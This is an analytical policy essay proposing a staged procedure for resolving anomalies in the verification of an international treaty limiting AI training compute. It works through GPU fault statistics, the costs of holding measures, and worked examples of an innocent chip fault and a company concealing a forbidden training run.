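| Step and time limit | Trigger | Evidence | Holding measure | Who decides | Closing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck, 6 hours | A chip, seal or reading fails a check | Repeat readings, and a search for a cause shared with other alarms | A block on deleting logs and stored data, and slower links between servers if 1,000 or more chips are in doubt | Software, under rules that both governments have approved | A log entry that both governments can read |
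| Technical question to the operator, 48 hours | The anomaly persists | Error logs, update records and repair records | The affected server leaves service, untouched and on camera | The monitors | A short note that names the cause |
| Joint examination, 5 days | No answer, or an unconvincing one | The chip, its casing and firmware, and a test under its original workload | Seals from both sides on the server | Examiners from both sides | A signed report, with a copy for each side |
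| Consultative commission, 14 days | Signs of tampering, a dispute between examiners, or too many open cases in a year | The report, and whatever the governments add | The same, unless both governments agree to ease it | Both governments | An agreed explanation, or a statement of each side's view |
| Site inspection, access within 48 hours, up to 5 days on site | A request from either government | The whole site, saved models and staff interviews | Checks at the exits, and a pause of the site if necessary | The inspection goes ahead unless 10 of the 13 council members outside the dispute vote to stop it | A factual report to the council |
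| Political decision, 30 days | The inspection report, or a refusal of access | The complete file | The same, until the decision | Nine of the same 13 members | Breach, no breach, or unresolved on the available evidence |

A case closes at the first step that resolves the anomaly, and a government can reopen it only with new evidence. If evidence might disappear, a government can request an inspection immediately, but the operator still gets 48 hours to explain before anyone draws a conclusion. If the United States and China were the only council members, they would need an annual quota of inspections that neither could refuse in place of the vote.

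The deadlines depend on how long ordinary faults last. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied errors on Delta, an American research system with 1,168 NVIDIA chips. Its servers were available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, about 500 of every 100,000 chips would be out of service at any moment, so one missed message can't justify opening a case. Clearing one fault on Delta took 23 hours, which is longer than the recheck allows but well within the 48 hours allowed for an answer.

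The five-day limit for the joint examination is tighter. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 chips at Meta. Engineers traced one group of 37 interruptions to seven machines, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. The examiners should therefore be able to extend their work once, as long as the holding measure stays in place.

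They should also work at the data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, normally requires an operator to give 14 days' notice before moving a chip, so sending it to a laboratory could take longer than the whole examination. The draft also counts broken chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. This rule is sensible because an operator could otherwise report a chip as scrap and use it somewhere else.

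### How many cases would reach each step

Suppose the agreement covers 100,000 chips, which cause 1,000 innocent alarms a year. The recheck, the question and the joint examination each explain 90% of the innocent cases that reach them. The number left over is

innocent cases left = alarms × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃)

where each c is the share of cases that one step explains. The operators have to answer 100 questions a year, the examiners look at 10 machines, and one case remains that the commission might have to discuss. Two governments can give one case a year proper attention, which they couldn't do with 1,000.

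The figure of 1,000 alarms may be too low. The job at Meta had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight chips in each server, 100,000 chips would have about 10,500 interruptions a year. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 newer chips. That rate would mean about 22,000 failures a year for 100,000 chips, though the sample is small. Many of these faults would last less than six hours or leave the attestation intact, so 1,000 alarms is still possible, but an agreement should have enough staff to handle several times that number.

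The 90% figure for the recheck is also uncertain. The closest available evidence is about restarts, which aren't the same as rechecks. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. In a smaller study, on 256 chips, restarts could resolve 73%. This wide range suggests that nobody should rely on the 90% figure before testing it.

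| Assumption | Left after the recheck | Left after the question | Left after the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 alarms, each step explains 90% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,500 alarms, each step explains 90% | 1,050 | 105 | About 10 |
| 1,000 alarms, the recheck explains only 23% | 770 | 77 | 8 |
| 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are hard to explain | 100 | 28 | 13 |

In the last row, the steps aren't independent. Each step explains only half of the hard cases but about 94% of the others, so the recheck still explains 90% overall. But after that, most of the remaining cases are hard, and 13 are left at the end instead of one.

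Real data centres have servers like this, which repeatedly cause failures although the usual health checks find nothing wrong. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) calls them "lemon nodes". The researchers identified 40 of them in two Meta clusters. An honest operator with such a server may have no explanation, and the examiners may not find one either.

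The same multiplication applies to a real breach:

chance that a breach gets past all three steps = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Each p is the chance that a step keeps a real breach under suspicion instead of accepting a false explanation. If each p is 0.95, 86% of breaches stay under suspicion through all three steps, but if each is 0.8, only 51% do. If there is one real breach a year and each p is 0.95, a case left after the examination has about a 46% chance of being a breach, or about 6% if the 13 innocent cases from the last row are also left. The commission should therefore still begin with questions.

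Independence may fail for breaches as well, because a forged update record that satisfies the monitors could also mislead the examiners. If one breach in five could fool every step and the rest could fool none, each step applied to all breaches would still flag 80% of them. The three steps together would catch 80%, rather than the 51% expected if they were independent, but they would miss the most skilful violators every time.

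### How far a training run gets in ten days

The MIRI draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The time a site needs to reach that limit is

days = limit / (chips × operations per second × share in use × 86,400)

The draft measures computing capacity in NVIDIA H100s, chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A site that runs 10,000 of them at 40% of capacity performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reaches the limit in 2.9 days. In ten days it performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the 3 × 10²⁴ that the draft gives for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025.

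A ten-day deadline like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention would therefore be useless without a holding measure. A violator could receive a question on the day its run began, finish the run and still answer on time. The five days in the MIRI draft would also be too long, since the site could perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. In the illustrative procedure, inspectors might not enter until 23 days after the alarm, when the site could have performed about 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

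The draft's article on disputes contains no holding measure. Another article lets the technical body restrict how fast chips calculate and exchange data, and requires operators to power off chips whose use the body can't verify. But it doesn't say that either should happen while a question is pending. The draft also has a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models that already existed. The same site would reach it in seven hours.

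A single chip is no such threat, because it would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The holding measure should therefore depend on how many chips are in doubt:

smallest dangerous group = limit / (operations per second × share in use × seconds until inspectors enter)

About 1,250 chips could reach the higher training limit in the 23 days before the inspection, so the illustrative procedure uses a threshold of 1,000. Below that threshold, the monitors can isolate a few servers as evidence and let the rest keep working. Above it, they have to stop possible training on the whole group within hours. For the lower limit of 10²³, the threshold would have to be about 100 chips.

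### Holding measures and their price

Data centres already isolate machines for their own reasons. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training an open language model, describes software that runs a short calculation on each machine before giving it work. If the calculation fails, the software cordons the machine, so it gets no new jobs, and moves the work elsewhere. An agreement could use the same function to isolate a server.

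Cordoning would need two changes. A cordoned server normally goes for repair, which could destroy the evidence, so it would need a clear "do not repair" label. Delta's operators also let running jobs finish before they take a server out of service. If the job may be the violation, the operator should instead save a copy of the job and stop it. The copy would stay on site as evidence, and the operator could use it to resume the work if the monitors cleared the case.

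Baker and colleagues warn that pausing whole clusters could be very expensive. Rental prices give a rough idea of the cost. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per chip-hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| What stops for five days | Chip-hours lost | Rental value |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 120 | About $330 |
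| One server with eight chips | 960 | About $2,600 |
| A site with 10,000 chips | 1.2 million | About $3.3 million |

At the median advertised price of $3.53, pausing the whole site would cost about $4.2 million. These prices also change quickly. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported a 22% rise in the month to 7 September. Newer chips cost more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives a list price of $9.50 an hour for NVIDIA's B300 at the cloud company Nebius from October, and at that price the pause would cost $11.4 million. The loss could be higher because customers might leave.

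Isolation is cheap by comparison. Suppose each of the 100 cases that reach an operator takes a server out of service for 48 hours, 10 servers stay out for the examination, and one stays out for the commission's two weeks. The lost time would be about 51,000 chip-hours a year, worth some $140,000, or less than 0.01% of the time available on 100,000 chips. Delta's servers were unavailable 0.5% of the time anyway. A five-day pause of a large site would cost more than 20 years of such isolation.

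Slowing the links between servers is a useful intermediate measure. The MIRI draft notes that current training methods need much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does. With slower links, a site could keep serving its customers but could hardly train a large model. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this measure, and the draft would restrict research on distributed training that could evade monitoring. A full pause would then be necessary only if the operator refused to slow the links or the doubt concerned the use of a finished model.

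A pause is at least easy to check. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, and note that an operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. A drop of that size would be obvious on any power meter.

If the monitors clear an operator after a pause, the agreement's budget should cover the rental value of the paused chips. Operators would then be less likely to resist pauses, and a bill of several million dollars would discourage the monitors from ordering them too readily.

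### When small cases add up

If a violator keeps each incident small enough to pass for a fault, no single case will justify an inspection, but the yearly total might. In the basic example, 10 innocent cases a year remain unresolved after the operator's answer. If they occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any particular total:

chance of exactly k cases = e^(−10) × 10^k / k!

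Chance alone would produce 20 or more cases in about 0.35% of years, or about once in 290 years. An agreement could send the matter to the commission whenever the count reached 20. If a violator added ten cases to the normal ten, the count would reach that trigger in a given year about 53% of the time. With a trigger of 16, the figure would be 84%, but an honest operator would face a review about once in 20 years. The lower trigger seems better if a review only means a closer look, and the higher one if a review brings penalties.

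The calculation holds only if the cases are independent. The seven troublesome machines at Meta caused about five interruptions each. If innocent cases came in groups of five, with two groups expected a year, the chance of reaching 20 cases in a year would be about 14%. The monitors should therefore count separate causes, so that five failures of one server count as one.

They should also account for how many operators they are watching. If 50 honest operators average ten cases a year each, at least one would reach 20 by chance in about 16% of years. A high count is a good reason to look for a pattern, such as many cases involving the same building or technician, but it doesn't prove a breach.

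### An innocent fault

At 2 a.m. on a Monday, one chip at a declared site stops sending valid attestations. By 8 a.m., the monitoring software has requested new ones several times without success. The other seven chips in the server are working normally, and no other site has reported the same problem. The server is taken out of service and its work is moved to a spare.

The monitors ask the operator for the chip's error log and repair records, and say they want to rule out an unauthorised modification. The operator replies on Tuesday evening that the processor managing the chip has stalled. Cui and colleagues found that more than 99% of such errors on Delta left the chip in an error state. But the log has a 40-minute gap just before the alarm. The operator truthfully explains that the logging program crashed too, but this sounds like an excuse.

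Examiners from both sides therefore visit the server. The seals and casing are intact, the firmware matches the approved version, and after a restart the chip passes every test. This could make the operator look worse for blaming a fault that nobody can find, but *LLM-PRISM* (2026) offers an innocent explanation. Heavy training work can trigger defects that manufacturers' stress tests would probably miss. The examiners give the chip the same work it was doing on Monday. Two days later the chip stalls again, and so does the logging program.

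Both sides sign a report that records a hardware fault, and the case closes after about a week. The operator has lost roughly $3,500 in rental income, and neither government has had to say anything in public.

Two things could easily have gone wrong. A technician might have restarted the chip out of habit on Monday morning and erased its memory. Or the fault might not have returned within five days. The examiners should then close the case as unresolved and keep it in the yearly count. The commission would have nothing useful to discuss unless there were also signs of tampering.

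### A real breach

Another company has 10,000 chips at a declared site and says it uses 4,000 of them to answer customers' questions. In fact, it is using those 4,000 to train a forbidden model, while a smaller model on the other chips answers the customers. At noon on a Friday, the monitors notice far more traffic between the servers than answering questions should produce, and reruns of sampled answers don't match the originals.

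The 4,000 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 7.2 days, almost exactly when the joint examination would end. Because the case involves more than 1,000 chips, the operator must slow the links within six hours, by six o'clock that evening. In that time, the run adds only about 3.5% of the limit.

On Sunday the company blames an unrecorded software update and automatic backups, and it sends a convincing update record. The monitors rerun the answers with the new settings, but the results still don't match. If the monitors had believed the record, they might have restored the fast links and closed the case. They should lift a holding measure on a large group only after a successful rerun, however convincing the explanation.

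The company then offers the examiners six servers it chose itself. The examiners instead pick servers at random and ask for Friday's stored data, which the company says it has deleted. Deleting it was a procedural breach, because the automatic block was already in force, but it doesn't prove that anyone trained a forbidden model. In the commission, the company's government asks for more time, and after 14 days the two sides still disagree.

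The other government requests an inspection. Seven of the 13 council members outside the dispute vote to stop it, but ten votes are needed, so inspectors enter on day 23. They find saved copies of the model and training records, and two employees confirm what the chips were doing. The council records a breach. Without the slower links, the company could have performed about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations by then.

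The result would have been different if the run had already been 70% complete when the alarm sounded. The company would then have needed only 52 more hours to finish, but its answer wasn't due for 54. A holding measure that waited for the answer would have come two hours after the run ended.

The company could also have divided the run among five sites with 800 chips each, so that no site reached the threshold. The threshold should therefore apply to the total number of an owner's chips that show the same anomaly. The host government might also refuse to enforce the slower links. The network monitors would reveal this within hours, and the other government could request an inspection immediately.

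### The time a violator gains

More than three weeks can pass between an alarm and an inspection, but under the procedure, slower links would stop most large-scale training within six hours. In that time, even a site using all its 10,000 chips could perform only about 9% of the operations allowed under the limit. Governments that expect cheating may think the delay helps cheats and argue that it would be safer to accuse first and talk afterwards. But an accusation wouldn't stop any chips, and with 1,000 innocent alarms a year, nearly all the accusations would be false.

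The holding measure is less effective against concealment. A partly trained model fits on a few storage drives, and the procedure doesn't include exit searches until a government requests an inspection. The company could smuggle a copy out during the first week and continue the training at a hidden site. For large cases, it would be reasonable to start these searches as soon as the links slow down, although employees would dislike them and some innocent companies would be searched.

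The objection is strongest for an undeclared building, where the monitors can't slow links, protect logs or read a meter. Training could continue there for as long as the questions do. A government with credible evidence about such a building should be able to request an inspection on the first day, while the owner is still preparing its answer.
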